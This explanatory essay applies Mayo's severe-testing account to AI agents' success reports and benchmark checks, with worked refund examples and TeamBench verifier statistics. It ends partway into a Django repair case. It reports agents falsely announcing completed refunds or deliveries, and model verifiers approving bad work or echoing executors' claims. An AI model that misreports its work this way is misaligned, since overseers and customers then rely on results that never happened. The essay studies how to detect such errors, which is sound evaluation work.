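# Judging whether an AI agent's success report has passed a severe test

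## What an agent's success report claims, and what a check looks at

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools and changing files, databases or other systems. When it stops, it usually leaves a success report, which is a statement in words or in a status field that the task is done. A check may follow, which is any procedure that returns pass or fail on the work, such as a test suite, a comparison of records, a second language model acting as judge, or a human reviewer. A success report and a passed check are both evidence that the task was done, but either can occur when it was not. Under the account that philosophers of science call severe testing, a pass supports a claim only to the extent that the test would probably have failed if the claim were false.

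### How an agent works and how a benchmark scores it

A language model on its own only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding tools, such as memory, a web browser or a computer interface, and the code that connects them to the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls these additions scaffolding. A customer-service agent might look up an order, read the shop's policy, ask the customer a question and then call a refund tool. Each call returns a result, such as a record or an error message, which the model reads before choosing the next step. The trajectory is the full record of these steps, including the tool calls and their results. The end state is the condition of the files, databases or systems when the agent stops.

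An agent's success report can disagree with what a check finds. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from the maker of the Claude models, describes an agent that ends by telling the customer that the flight is booked. The flight is booked only if a reservation exists in the database, so a check looks for one there.

A benchmark is a collection of tasks, each with a fixed starting state and a check. Researchers run the agent on every task, apply the check when the agent stops, and publish the share of tasks that pass. A well-known example is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), in which a language model plays a customer and the agent uses tools to work on a shop's or an airline's records. In one sample task, the agent must file a return for a water bottle, with the refund going to a particular credit card, and tell the customer two dollar amounts. However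 the conversation goes, the run passes if the final database is identical to the one that the correct actions would have produced and both amounts appear in the agent's messages. Newer benchmarks still use this scheme. For example, *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) also compares the final database with a reference state after the run ends, and notes that the pass-or-fail result does not show where a run went wrong.

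Other checks look elsewhere. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, the successor to τ-bench, list five kinds of criterion:

- a comparison of databases
- an assertion about the end state, for instance that a phone's service is connected
- an assertion in plain language about the conversation
- a check that the agent passed on required information
- a search of the trajectory for each action in the reference solution

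Each task uses some subset of these, so a "pass" can rest on quite different evidence from one task to the next.

### Four facts behind the word "success"

People use "success" to mean that the task was done, that the agent said it was done, that a check passed, or that somebody reported the pass. Any of these can be true without the others.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, uses the term false success for a success report that the end state contradicts, as when an airline agent announces a $686 refund to the customer's card but the database has no record of one. In *RUIBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate robots, most failed episodes ended in a claim of completion. *CodeActionBench* (2026), another robotics benchmark, calls a success claim on a failed attempt an "overclaim" and a failure claim on a successful one an "underclaim". Some agents finish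 the job and make no claim, which happened in 3 of one agent's 34 successful attempts. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) adds that a response may express doubt about a result that already holds. These errors can change scores substantially when the score depends on the agent recognising that it has finished. *Bounded Loops* (2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues on agents that act through a physical or simulated body, in which systems that reached the goal about equally often differed by up to 19.7 percentage points in measured success.

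A check may ignore the agent's statements. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes two runs of a task in which the agent had to deliver audio clips and report the delivery status accurately. In both runs, the agent tried to deliver the clips before it had permission, and the tool rejected the call. One agent apologised for the error, while the other told the user that it had delivered the clips. Both later obtained permission and completed the delivery, and both received the same full reward because the check covered only the final state. Passing this check is decent evidence that the clips arrived, but no evidence that the agent reported the delivery status accurately throughout the run.

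Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, use the term outcome validity for whether passing a check means the task is finished. Tasks often include more than their checks examine. Yao and colleagues concede that a pass on τ-bench may be necessary but not sufficient, since an agent could issue a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, against the shop's policy, and still leave exactly the right database behind. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, describes the end state with two terms from program specification. The postcondition is the change the user asked for, and the frame condition is that everything else stays as it was. In a task from AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, the agent must send payment requests to coworkers who owe money for a dinner.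 Abrich repeated the last request of a correct run, so that one coworker received two. The benchmark's tests still passed the run, because they match requests to people without counting the requests.

Whether work counts as done also depends on the deadline. *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) compared agents' completion reports with the actual state of the system they were working on. Of 21 false reports in one set of trials, 5 concerned work that did reach the required state, but after a 30-second deadline.

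Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, describe a benchmark score as the output of a pipeline that runs from building the task through recording and scoring the trajectory to reporting the result, with errors possible at every stage. Even without errors, whoever reports the result chooses how to present it. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% chance of passing each attempt has about a 42% chance of passing all three attempts. The same agent has a 98% chance of passing at least one of the three. Both figures are correct, but a reader's impression of the agent will depend heavily on which one is reported.

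### A refund and three checks

In an invented example, a shop owes a customer $60 for a returned lamp. She paid by bank card, but her profile with the shop also lists an older account that now belongs to someone else. The shop's agent has a refund tool that takes an order number, an amount and any account on the profile. The agent's task is to send $60 to the card she used and change nothing else.

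The shop could check the work in three ways. A message check passes if the agent reports the refund in its closing message. An error check passes if the refund request returned no error. A ledger check passes if the shop's payment record shows the right amount refunded to the right account and no other changes.

| What happened | Message check | Error check | Ledger check |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 went to the card that paid | pass | pass | pass |
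| The tool rejected the request, and the agent announced a refund anyway | pass | fail | fail |
| $60 went to the old account | pass | pass | fail |
| $60 went to the card twice | pass | pass | fail |

All three checks pass when the refund is correct, so a pass alone doesn't distinguish them. If the money had gone to the old account, the tool would still have accepted the request and the agent would still have announced a refund, so the error check and the message check would have passed, but the ledger check would have failed.

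Real refund tools leave room for mistakes of this sort. The return tool in τ-bench takes an order, a list of items and a payment method, and returns an error if the payment method is not on the customer's profile. This check catches an invented account number but does not by itself catch the wrong choice between two accounts on the profile. At the payment company Stripe, a refund can only go back to the payment method used for the original charge, according to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*. Money would reach the wrong account there because the agent refunded the wrong charge, such as one for another customer's order. The agent could also get the amount wrong, since Stripe takes partial refunds in the smallest unit of the currency, and an agent that enters 60, meaning dollars, has requested sixty cents.

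Checking the end state is therefore not enough if the check covers the wrong part of it. Anthropic's guide includes an illustrative evaluation of a refund agent. It requires the agent to verify the customer's identity and keep the refund to $100 or less, and it requires the database to show a resolved ticket and a processed refund. It doesn't specify which account should receive the money, so all these conditions could hold even if the lamp refund went to the old account.

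The ledger check is also limited, because a ledger records only what the shop has sent. Stripe's *Understanding refund statuses* explains that the status "Refunded" means only that the refund has started, with no guarantee that it has reached the customer. Her bank may return the money, which can take up to 30 days. A pass on the ledger check supports the claim that the shop issued the correct refund, which is what "done" means in the lamp case. Checking whether the customer has her $60 back requires looking at a different record later.

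### The two-by-two table

For any check, each run falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the task was done and whether the run passed the check. Suppose the shop has 100 such refunds to make, and an auditor later determines whether each was made correctly. The agent got 80 right. In 15 it paid the wrong account, and in 5 the tool rejected the request and the agent gave up. The error check passed 76 of the 80 correct refunds and failed the other 4 because a first request had timed out before the agent tried again. It also passed all 15 refunds that went to the wrong account.

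| | Error check passes | Error check fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task done | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Task not done | 15 | 5 | 20 |

Two rates describe the check, and each comes from a single row. The true pass rate, β, is the probability that the check passes when the agent did the task, here 76 out of 80, or 0.95. The false pass rate, α, is the probability that the check passes when the agent did not do the task, here 15 out of 20, or 0.75. (Many statistics textbooks use β for the opposite quantity, the probability of missing something that is there.) If the agent had ended all 100 runs by announcing a refund, the message check would have passed every run, making both its rates 1, while the ledger check would have rejected all 20 runs where the agent did not do the task.

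The false pass rate, α, is the share of failed runs that a check passes, not the share of passes that are wrong. The error check passed 91 runs, of which 15 were bad, so about 16% of its passes were wrong, although its α was 0.75. The 16% depends on the agent as well as the check, and would rise with a worse agent. α does not depend on how often the agent fails, but it does depend on how it fails. The error check caught every rejected request and none of the misdirected payments, so 0.75 is an average over this particular mix of failures. If the agent's only failures were payments to the wrong account, α would be 1.

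Published audits need the same care. Dong and colleagues examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures and judged 15.3% of those verdicts wrong. In 16 runs the agent had done the task, so they belong in the cell for work that was done but failed the check. Another 7 were broken tasks, such as a question about a laptop's battery level on a virtual machine that had no battery data, and these do not belong in that cell. The 16 runs are not enough to calculate β, because β needs all the runs in which the task was done and the sample contains no runs that passed. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the audit cannot estimate wrong passes either.

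People sometimes disagree about what counts as completing a task. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench after it found a loophole in the airline's policy and used it to get the customer a better result than the expected solution would have. Whether the model completed the task depends on whether the goal was to follow the expected solution or to serve the customer.

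The bottom row is usually harder to fill in, because people tend to stop investigating after a pass, whereas a failure gives them a reason to look again. The check also can't reveal its own mistakes. Abrich therefore reads the application's records separately, before the benchmark's verifier returns its result, and counts a pass as a false positive only if those records show the wrong effect. Most people who read a success report or a benchmark score have only the pass and perhaps a description of the check that produced it. They have to judge when that is strong evidence that the task was done.

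## What makes a test severe

The philosopher Karl Popper held that science advances by trying to refute its theories. He accepted an observation as support for a theory only if it came from a severe test, one the theory had run a real risk of failing. He called a theory that had withstood serious criticism corroborated. Such a theory might be true, but corroboration described only its past performance and gave no reason to rely on it in future. Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, connect this view with Popper's rejection of induction, the inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. Calling a testing method reliable would have meant accepting induction.

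People who read that an agent's work has passed a check usually want to act on that result, for instance by closing the customer's ticket, so knowing only that a claim has survived past tests is of limited use to them. The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo and the econometrician Aris Spanos keep Popper's demand for risky tests but allow a positive conclusion when a claim survives one.

### Popper's formula and what it left out

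Popper did propose a measure of severity. Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity in Popper's Philosophy*, gives it as the probability of the evidence e given the hypothesis h and background knowledge b, divided by the probability of e given b alone:

p(e given h and b) ÷ p(e given b)

A high ratio means that the hypothesis predicts something people would not otherwise expect. In the refund example, the error check passed 95% of the correct refunds and 91% of all refunds. With those frequencies as background knowledge, the ratio for the claim that a refund was correct is 0.95 ÷ 0.91, or about 1.04. This is close to 1, the ratio at which the evidence would make no difference.

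Popper also required the evidence to come from a sincere attempt at refutation, though "sincere" did not refer to the tester's state of mind. On Rubin's reading, an attempt is sincere if the predicted result is improbable on background knowledge alone (well under one half) and a serious, accepted rival theory predicts something different. The error check is not a sincere test in this sense, because 91% of refunds pass it anyway. Popper conceded that nobody could formalise sincerity. Mayo (2025) complains in *Severe Testing* that he never worked severity out adequately and that his proposals shifted over the years. In *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (Gelman, Haig and colleagues, 2019), the psychologist Brian Haig credits her with adding practical detail, missing from Popper's account, on how to construct a strong test.

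### The two conditions

Mayo first set out her account at length in a 1996 book. In the version that she and Spanos published ten years later, a hypothesis H passes a severe test T with data x₀ if two conditions hold:

- (S-1) x₀ agrees with H.
- (S-2) If H were false, T would, with very high probability, have produced a result that accords less well with H than x₀ does.

Their example is a student who scores very high on a challenging exam. The score agrees with the claim that she has mastered most of the material, so (S-1) holds. A student who had not mastered most of it would almost never score that high, so (S-2) holds too. On an exam that nearly everyone aces, the same score would still agree with the claim, but (S-2) would fail. The student and her answers can be the same in both cases, with the only difference being how other students would have scored.

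Severity therefore depends on three things, which Mayo and Spanos write as SEV(test, outcome, claim). An easier exam lowers it, and so does a lower score on the same exam. A stronger claim also lowers it, such as the claim that the student could teach the course, since many people who could not teach it would score just as well. A description of a test as severe is incomplete unless it names the outcome and the claim.

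Severity measures how well a test has probed a claim H, not how probable H is. Mayo and Spanos (2011), in *Error Statistics*, attach error probabilities to the methods of inference, because a claim about how the data arose is either right or wrong. Mayo (2018), in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, remarks that claims may be "probable" and yet "terribly tested by these data". If an agent gets 99 refunds in 100 right and announces success every time, its latest refund is probably correct, but the announcement doesn't test whether it is. A standard objection to the account is that a claim can also pass a severe test and still be improbable.

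The words "if H were false" in (S-2) cover every way in which H could be false within the model under test. In an example from Mayo (2025), seeing one white swan does hardly anything to exclude the hypotheses that 30% or 60% of swans are white. Yet the sighting seems to be overwhelming evidence that 90% are white if the only rival considered is that all swans are black, which it refutes. A check on an agent's work also excludes too few alternatives if it would catch an agent that did no work but would miss one that paid the wrong account.

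### The weak and the strong principle

Mayo draws a negative and a positive principle from these conditions. Weak severity holds that data that agree with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method could hardly have found flaws in the claim even if there were any. Strong severity holds that passing a test is evidence for a claim if the test was highly capable of finding flaws and found few or none. In *Possibility-theoretic statistical inference offers performance and probativeness assurances*, Cella and Martin (2023) criticise the way Mayo turns these principles into numbers, but they expect most readers to find the principles themselves uncontroversial.

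In *Excursion 1 Tour I (2nd stop)* (2018), an excerpt from her book, Mayo says the weak principle is easier to justify and that readers who accept only that principle can still accept much of her account. It also takes an evaluator much less work to apply. If the shop's agent always announces a refund, the message check cannot fail, so the evaluator can dismiss a pass without knowing how often refunds go wrong or collecting more records.

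Under the strong principle, someone must also have grounds, beyond the pass itself, for thinking that a flaw would have shown up. Such grounds include knowledge of how the check works or how it has treated bad work. Mayo and Spanos disagree with Popper here, because they regard a test as good only if its error probabilities are demonstrably low, and they accept that demonstrating this takes induction.

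### Eighteen passes out of twenty

The examination example is qualitative, but (S-2) yields a number when the probabilities of the possible results are known. Suppose an agent attempts 20 independent tasks of one kind, each with the same unknown probability of passing a check (the agent's pass rate), and 18 attempts pass. How severely has the claim "the pass rate is above 0.7" passed?

A result of 18 out of 20 agrees with the claim, which settles (S-1). For (S-2), a result that accords less well with the claim is any number of passes below 18. The claim is false if the pass rate is 0.7 or anything lower. The calculation uses 0.7 exactly because that is the hardest case: at lower rates, a result below 18 is even more likely. With X for the number of passes, the binomial formula gives the chances of the results that are at least as good as the one observed:

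- P(X = 18) = 190 × 0.7¹⁸ × 0.3² ≈ 0.028
- P(X = 19) = 20 × 0.7¹⁹ × 0.3 ≈ 0.007
- P(X = 20) = 0.7²⁰ ≈ 0.001

Before rounding, these sum to about 0.035, so the severity, which is the probability of fewer than 18 passes, is about 0.96. Repeating the same steps with other boundary values gives the severity of stronger claims.

| Claim about the pass rate | Chance of 18 or more passes at the boundary | Severity |
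|---|---|---|
| above 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| above 0.8 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| above 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.32 |

The agent passed 90% of its tasks, but this is poor evidence that its pass rate is above 90%. An agent with a pass rate of exactly 0.9 would do at least this well about two times in three. Mayo recommends reporting at least one claim that the data do not support alongside the claims they do support, and "above 0.9" would be a good choice here. The opposite claim, "at most 0.9", is also poorly tested. Its severity is the probability of more than 18 passes at a pass rate of 0.9, which is only 0.39.

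Severity depends on the number of tasks and how many the agent passes. If the agent had passed all 20 tasks, the claim "above 0.9" would have had a severity of 0.88. If it had passed 15, even "above 0.7" would have had a severity of only 0.58. With 180 passes out of 200, the same proportion as 18 out of 20, the severity of "above 0.8" rises from 0.79 to over 0.999.

These numbers depend on the assumptions behind the formula. If the 20 tasks are small variations on one task, they are not independent, because an agent that can do one can probably do most of them. Reporting only the best of several runs would also invalidate the figures. Mayo calls a severity figure an "indication" until the statistical model's assumptions have been checked.

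Even when every assumption holds, the calculation is about how often the agent's work passes the check, which may be very different from how often the agent does the task correctly. The shop's error check passed 75% of the refunds that the agent got wrong. An agent that got every refund wrong, with the same mix of mistakes, would have a pass rate of 0.75. The claim that its pass rate is above 0.7 would be true, and 18 passes out of 20 would test that claim with a severity of 0.96.

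### How severity differs from a p-value

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if a reference hypothesis, called the null hypothesis, is true. The middle column of the table lists three p-values, one for each boundary, and severity is one minus the p-value. Cella and Martin show that this relationship holds generally for claims that a quantity exceeds some value.

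Researchers commonly report one p-value for one null hypothesis, which can hide how large an effect the data support. Against the null hypothesis that the pass rate is at most 0.7, both 18 passes out of 20 and 1,437 out of 2,000 give a p-value of about 0.04. But the claim that the pass rate is above 0.75 has a severity of 0.91 in the first case and less than 0.001 in the second, where the agent passed only 72% of the tasks. A large enough test can detect a trivially small margin over 0.7. Mayo and Spanos point out that people often get this backwards and treat such a result as stronger evidence because the sample was larger.

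Mayo (2025) answers an objection from van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers that severity does not depend on what is normal. Her usual example is a plant whose discharged water should average no more than 150 degrees Fahrenheit. A sample of 100 measurements averages 152 degrees, with a standard error of 1 degree. The claim that the true mean is above 151 degrees has a severity of 0.84, and the claim that it is above 153 has a severity of 0.16. Her critics object that the 0.16 would be the same if the normal temperature were 100 degrees. Mayo replies that the reference value still matters to the test, and that anyone who infers a mean of at least 153 from such a sample is following a procedure that would be wrong 84% of the time.

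The critics' arithmetic is correct. In the agent's case too, the claim that the pass rate is above 0.9 has a severity of 0.32 whether agents of this kind normally pass 20% of such tasks or 85%. This would be a defect if severity were meant to reflect everything known about the claim, but it measures only how well these 20 tasks have excluded pass rates of 0.9 and below, which doesn't depend on how other agents usually perform.

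### Severity and power

The power of a test against a particular alternative is the probability that the result will reach a preset cut-off if that alternative is true. Suppose an evaluator decides in advance to conclude that the pass rate is above 0.7 if the agent passes at least 18 of 20 tasks. If the true rate is 0.9, the agent has a 0.68 chance of reaching the cut-off, which is the test's power against 0.9.

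Mayo and Spanos show that the more power a test has against 0.9, the less a positive result supports a rate above 0.9. High power means that an agent with a rate of exactly 0.9 would usually reach the cut-off, so reaching it is little reason to think that the rate is higher. When the result lands exactly on the cut-off, the severity for the claim that the rate is above 0.9 is one minus the power, which is the 0.32 in the table.

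High power is useful when the agent falls short of the cut-off. If an agent with a pass rate of 0.9 would very probably have passed at least 18 tasks, and this agent passes fewer, that is evidence of a lower rate. But the power is the same whether the agent passed 17 tasks or 5, because an evaluator computes it from the cut-off before seeing any results. Severity depends on the actual result. If the agent passes 14 tasks, the severity for the claim that its rate is at most 0.9 is the probability of more than 14 passes at a rate of 0.9, or about 0.99.

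Severity is easy to confuse with power. The statistician Cosma Shalizi admits in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, his Bactra Review piece on Mayo's 1996 book, that he at first treated them as the same thing. In *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* (2026), the philosopher Clark Glymour rejects the common description of severity as "attained power", meaning power recalculated with the observed result as the cut-off. He notes that for a claim that a quantity exceeds some value, severity and attained power sum to 1, so they carry the same information but answer different questions. Mayo and Spanos had already stated the same relationship in a footnote, so there is little disagreement about the mathematics.

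Glymour's second argument concerns large samples. Power against a fixed alternative approaches 1 as the sample grows, because the results fall further from the cut-off. Severity has no fixed cut-off. Glymour shows that if the true value lies exactly on the boundary of the claim, severity is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, however large the sample. An evaluator who accepts claims at a severity of 0.95 or more will then wrongly accept this one 5% of the time, and more data will not lower that rate. To bring it towards zero, the evaluator has to raise the threshold towards 1 as the sample grows, and no single schedule for raising it works equally well for all alternatives.

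This limits fixed thresholds, but only when the true pass rate is exactly at the threshold. Otherwise, more data help. For an agent whose true pass rate is 0.9, the severity of "above 0.8" tends towards 1 as tasks accumulate, while "above 0.9" remains unsettled. In the example with 180 passes out of 200, the severity of "above 0.9" is only 0.44. Severity is little help to an evaluator who needs to know whether a rate is just above 0.9, but few decisions about agents depend on a difference that small.

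Other critics think the measure is too generous. Rochefort-Maranda (2022), in *The severity score is fundamentally flawed*, argues that it favours rejections of the null hypothesis that are due to sampling error. Small tests are especially prone to this, because only a lucky result may be high enough to reach the cut-off. A reply on Mayo's blog, *A statistically significant result indicates H when POW(H) is low* (2022), attributes the exaggeration to using the observed average as the estimate instead of calculating a lower bound. The agent's 18 passes may well have been lucky, and the low severity of the claim "above 0.9" is a reason not to take 90% at face value, but it offers less protection to a reader who sees only the claim that passed.

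Cella and Martin accept Mayo's figures for claims such as "above 0.8" after a positive result. They object to the figures she gives after a negative result, such as the 0.99 for "at most 0.9" when the agent passed 14 tasks. The investigator can choose such claims after seeing the data, and Mayo makes no adjustment for the extra chances of error. They argue that if the investigator wants to control the error rate over every claim that might come up, the original test can give these claims no support. An evaluator can avoid much of the problem by choosing which claims to assess before running the agent.

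### Severity and long-run error rates

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed the theory of tests on which Mayo and Spanos build. Neyman justified a test on the grounds that people who follow its rule over many uses will seldom be wrong. In the examination example, anyone who always infers mastery from so high a score will rarely make a mistake. Mayo and Spanos think the inference is sound because of what the score indicates about this student. Mayo considers good long-run performance necessary but not sufficient for severity.

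The error rate has to describe the test that the work actually went through. Suppose a company sends 99 of every 100 jobs to a reviewer who passes 1% of bad work, and the remaining job to a reviewer who passes everything. Overall, only about 2% of bad work gets through. But if the company knows that a particular job went to the second reviewer, the 2% doesn't apply to that job, and its pass is no evidence that the work is good.

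Prasanta Bandyopadhyay, who reviewed Mayo's 2018 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, doubts that long-run performance is even necessary. His example is a structure in a cell that looks the same under an optical microscope and an electron microscope. The instruments rely on different branches of physics, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence if both produced the same illusion. Mayo accepted this reasoning in her earlier work without asking how often such agreements had occurred before, and Bandyopadhyay finds no explanation in the 2018 book for why frequencies are now essential. Mayo and Spanos do allow purely qualitative judgements of severity, such as how hard an exam is, which reduces the conflict. An evaluator of an agent's work can use both kinds of support. They may know how often a check has missed planted mistakes, or only that two checks use unrelated records and are unlikely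 to be wrong in the same way.

### What Popper and Mayo count as part of the test

Rubin's comparison shows a deeper difference between Popper and Mayo. Popper's formula depends only on the publicly stated hypothesis, evidence and background knowledge, not on how the researcher chose them. Mayo assesses the severity of the whole procedure that produced the result, including any steps the researcher left out of the report.

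Rubin describes a researcher who runs three tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, and reports only the one that succeeded. The chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, so the minimum severity on Mayo's measure falls from 0.95 to 0.86, while Popper's measure stays the same. Popper trusted scientists to make up for individual bias by publicly criticizing one another's theories. Mayo objects that this leaves readers to judge the evidence by their own biased intuitions. Defenders of Popper's approach reply that hers makes the strength of evidence depend on a researcher's private intentions.

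Popper's safeguard needs time and willing critics. A physical theory gets both, but an agent's report of a $60 refund may get neither before the shop closes the ticket. The agent's unreported steps are also easier to recover than a scientist's intentions, because the trajectory records them. Popper wanted to test universal theories, whereas Mayo's account, as Rubin notes, supports local claims tied to a particular experimental setting, and "this refund went to the right card" is a very local claim.

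## How severity applies to a single pass

When an agent finishes a task and a check passes it, the claim H is "the task was done" and the evidence is the pass. The evidence agrees with H, as condition (S-1) requires, if the check passes finished work more often than unfinished work. Condition (S-2) concerns how probable a worse result would have been if the agent had not done the task. A pass-or-fail check has only one worse result, a fail, so the severity of a pass is

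P(the check fails, if the task was not done) = 1 − α

The severity of a pass is therefore 0.25 for the shop's error check and 0 for its message check.

### What carries over from Mayo and Spanos

The two conditions come from Mayo and Spanos. For many statistical tests, 1 − α is only the minimum severity, where α is the false positive rate. As Rubin explains, a test with a 5% false positive rate guarantees a "worst case" severity of 0.95, and a result far beyond the cut-off can have a higher severity. A check that returns only pass or fail can't give a result stronger than a pass, so the severity of a pass is exactly 1 − α.

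Applying the definition to a single task extends it. Mayo and Spanos say that a hypothesis "cannot merely be an event", because it must assign a probability to every possible result of the test. The claim "the pass rate is 0.7" does this, but "this refund went to the right card" describes an event and implies nothing about how often a check passes. The evaluator therefore has to supply α and β separately, from knowledge of how the check treats bad and good work. Mayo and Spanos allow for this extension by suggesting that the idea applies to detecting any error or flaw.

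An error rate can bear on a single refund for the same reason it can bear on a single student's exam score. Mayo (2020), in *Replying to a review of Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, gives an everyday example. She weighs herself on three scales before and after a trip. All three show a gain of more than four pounds, and none shows any change in the weight of a book. These checks would very probably have exposed a faulty scale, so the readings are good evidence about her weight now.

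### The likelihood ratio

Severity can be high even when a pass is worthless. A check that ignores the work and passes one run in a hundred at random fails 99% of bad work, so 1 − α is 0.99, but it also fails 99% of good work. Its passes do not satisfy (S-1) because they are no more likely when the agent did the task than when it did not, and 1 − α alone does not show this.

A pass multiplies the odds that the agent did the task by the likelihood ratio, β ÷ α. The odds are the probability that the agent did the task divided by the probability that it did not. The random check has a ratio of 0.01 ÷ 0.01, or 1, so a pass leaves the odds unchanged. The message check passes everything, but its ratio is also 1, because the ratio is 1 whenever α and β are equal, whatever the pass rate. The error check does slightly better, at 0.95 ÷ 0.75, or about 1.27.

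This ratio is an addition to Mayo's account. She criticises a closely related measure, the Bayes factor, because it depends only on how probable the data are under two competing hypotheses. She argues that this makes it insensitive to the error probabilities of the method that produced the data. This criticism matters little for a single run of a check, because α and β are themselves error probabilities. It matters more when the agent can run the check again.

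Suppose an unreliable check passes good work with probability β = 0.9 and bad work with probability α = 0.2, and its errors are independent between runs. One pass has a likelihood ratio of 4.5. If the agent may try up to three times and reports only the pass, bad work gets through with probability 1 − 0.8³, or about 0.49, while good work almost always does, so the ratio for the reported pass is only about 2. For an evaluator who saw two fails before the pass, the ratio would be (0.1² × 0.9) ÷ (0.8² × 0.2), or about 0.07, which is fairly strong evidence that the work is bad. Both α and β therefore have to describe everything the agent did to obtain the pass, including attempts it left out of its report.

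### Model verifiers in TeamBench

*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has enough data to calculate both rates for language models acting as verifiers. It divided each task among a planner, which read the full requirements, an executor, which edited the files, and a verifier, which approved or rejected the result. The verifier could read the requirements, the files and the executor's test logs, but could not run anything itself. Three small models filled the three roles in all 27 possible combinations, and each combination attempted 25 tasks three times, for a total of 2,025 runs. A script then graded the final files, and its grade is used here as the ground truth for whether the task was done.

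In 1,083 runs, the verifier returned a verdict that Kim and colleagues could compare with the script's grade.

| Verifier | Bad work approved (α) | Good work approved (β) | Severity of an approval | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 157 of 432 (0.36) | 117 of 121 (0.97) | 0.64 | 2.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 140 of 233 (0.60) | 98 of 98 (1.00) | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| Gemini-3 Flash | 87 of 113 (0.77) | 70 of 86 (0.81) | 0.23 | 1.06 |
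| All three | 384 of 778 (0.49) | 285 of 305 (0.93) | 0.51 | 1.9 |

Overall, the verifiers approved 49.4% of the bad work and rejected 6.6% of the good work. An approval therefore has a severity of about 0.51 and slightly less than doubles the odds that the task was done. Gemini-3 Flash is a real example of a verifier with α close to β. Of the 199 submissions it judged, 43% were good. It approved 157, of which 45% were good, so choosing submissions at random would have worked almost as well.

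Kim and colleagues read the 384 wrong approvals and describe three recurring patterns. Some verifiers approved work without looking at the executor's evidence. Others repeated the executor's claim to have finished, and some edited the work when they should have been judging it.

The other 942 runs have no valid verdict because of software errors, time-outs or verifier turns that never finished. Kim and colleagues also report a false pass rate of 22.3% (384 of 1,720), which counts all 942 as bad work that the verifier did not approve. Using this rate would raise the severity to 0.78 without making the verifiers better judges. If missing verdicts were equally common for good and bad work, α would fall to about 0.26 and β to about 0.50, leaving the ratio at 1.9. If all 942 runs really were bad, the ratio would be about 4.2, but the improvement would come from the run having produced a verdict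 at all. For someone who already has a verdict and wants to know what the verifier's approval adds, the relevant false pass rate is 49.4%.

The script is itself a check that can be wrong. Kim and colleagues audited the benchmark's graders and identified 57 tasks that met their standards. On runs from those tasks, severity was 0.61, which is better than 0.51, but verifiers still approved 38.7% of the work that the script rejected.

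Human verifiers were not clearly better. In 11 sessions with people in all three roles, the verifier approved every submission, but the script passed none. That comparison is probably too harsh, because Kim and colleagues could not fully reproduce one of the required tests when they graded the sessions afterwards. Half the submissions satisfied at least 83% of the script's checks.

### Severity against each kind of failure

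An agent can fail a task by doing nothing, by doing only part of it, by acting on the wrong object, or by doing what the user asked and damaging something else. A check may catch some of these failures and miss others, so it has a separate severity against each. The overall false pass rate is an average:

α = w₁α₁ + w₂α₂ + …

Here w₁ is the share of the agent's failures that are of the first kind, and α₁ is the probability that the check passes a failure of that kind.

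Suppose the shop adds a card check, which passes if the payment record contains a $60 refund to the card used for the purchase. The check catches a missing refund, a refund of $30 or a refund to the old account, but it passes a run in which the agent refunded the $60 twice. The table applies the check to two invented agents.

| Failure | Share of agent A's failures | Share of agent B's failures | Card check's false pass rate |
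|---|---|---|---|
| No refund | 50% | 10% | 0 |
| Only $30 refunded | 20% | 10% | 0 |
| $60 to the old account | 25% | 30% | 0 |
| $60 to the card twice | 5% | 50% | 1 |
| Average α | 0.05 | 0.50 | |

On the same check, a pass has an average severity of 0.95 for agent A and 0.50 for agent B. For both agents, the pass has a severity of 0 against double payments.

The average can also get worse as an agent improves. If agent A's developers use the card check to find and fix failures, they will remove the ones it catches. The agent will then make far fewer mistakes, but those left will be double payments, which the check misses, so α will rise to 1. The TeamBench figures are averages of this kind, over the failures of three particular models on 25 tasks. The three verifiers did not all judge the same submissions, so some of the gap between them may reflect differences in the submissions.

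Mayo and Spanos calculate severity for the worst case. This was easy in the earlier example with 18 passes out of 20, because a pass rate of exactly 0.7 was harder to rule out than any lower rate. The ways to fail a task have no such order, and someone can usually invent a failure that a given check would miss, as Abrich did by repeating a payment request. If every possible failure counted, the worst case would give almost every check a severity of 0. It is more useful to write a list of failures first and report the lowest severity on that list.

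The average suits routine work by an agent whose failures the evaluator has already studied. The worst case on the list is safer when a single missed failure could do serious damage, or when developers have trained the agent to pass this particular check, because that training can favour failures the check misses.

Evidence from the run may settle which figure to use. If the trajectory shows that agent A sent the refund request twice, the card check's average severity of 0.95 no longer applies, because the failure to worry about is now double payment, which the card check cannot detect. Similarly, the average for two reviewers doesn't apply to a job known to have gone to the careless one.

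### A repair that passed the wrong way

*When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) examines a real example from Django, a Python framework for building websites. Programs often hold output in a buffer, and "flushing" sends it on immediately. Django's command-line tools print through a wrapper around the real output stream, but calling flush on the wrapper did not flush the stream. The agent's task was to fix this.

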